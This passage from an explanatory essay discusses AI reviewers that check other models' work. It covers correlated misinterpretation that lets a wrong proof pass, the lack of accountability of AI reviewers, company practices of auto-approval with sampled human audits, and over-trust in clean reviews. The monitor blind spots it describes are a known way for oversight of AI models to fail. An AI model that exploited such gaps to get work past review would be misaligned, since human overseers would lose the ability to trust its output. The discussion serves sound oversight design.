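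An AI reviewer can explain the theorem in ordinary language or look for useless programs that would satisfy it. But if the reviewer and the model that wrote the theorem misinterpret the bank's request in the same way, the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement and neither model will detect the error.

### Who answers for the result

An AI reviewer can find errors, but it can't take responsibility for the ones it misses. It can't pay compensation or lose a professional licence. Product designs reflect this limit. The documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review* states that findings neither approve nor block a change, and the company's announcement calls approval "a human call".

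Inside Anthropic, the division is less strict. Clinton describes code that Claude both reviews and merges, though people must still approve every change to some codebases. The company logs each automated approval, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Intercom automatically approves 19% of its code changes. In these cases, people take responsibility by deciding which changes a model may approve and how many approvals to audit, rather than by reading each change.

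Accepting work that only an AI reviewer has checked can be reasonable if managers know the error rate and can tolerate the losses. A manager who accepts the 76 outputs passed by the first reviewer in the screening example should expect four errors. Yang and colleagues recommend leaving agents unsupervised only for narrow changes with minor consequences. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. A person's name would then be on the approval even though nobody had judged the risk.

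A company selling AI reviews could take responsibility by promising to pay for missed errors, but like any other insurer of AI work, it would struggle to price the cover for the memo about Brazil. An AI reviewer could confirm that the tariff figures match their sources and point out that the plan doesn't account for a fall in the currency. The directors would still have to decide how much their own company can afford to lose, and explain that decision to shareholders if it went wrong.
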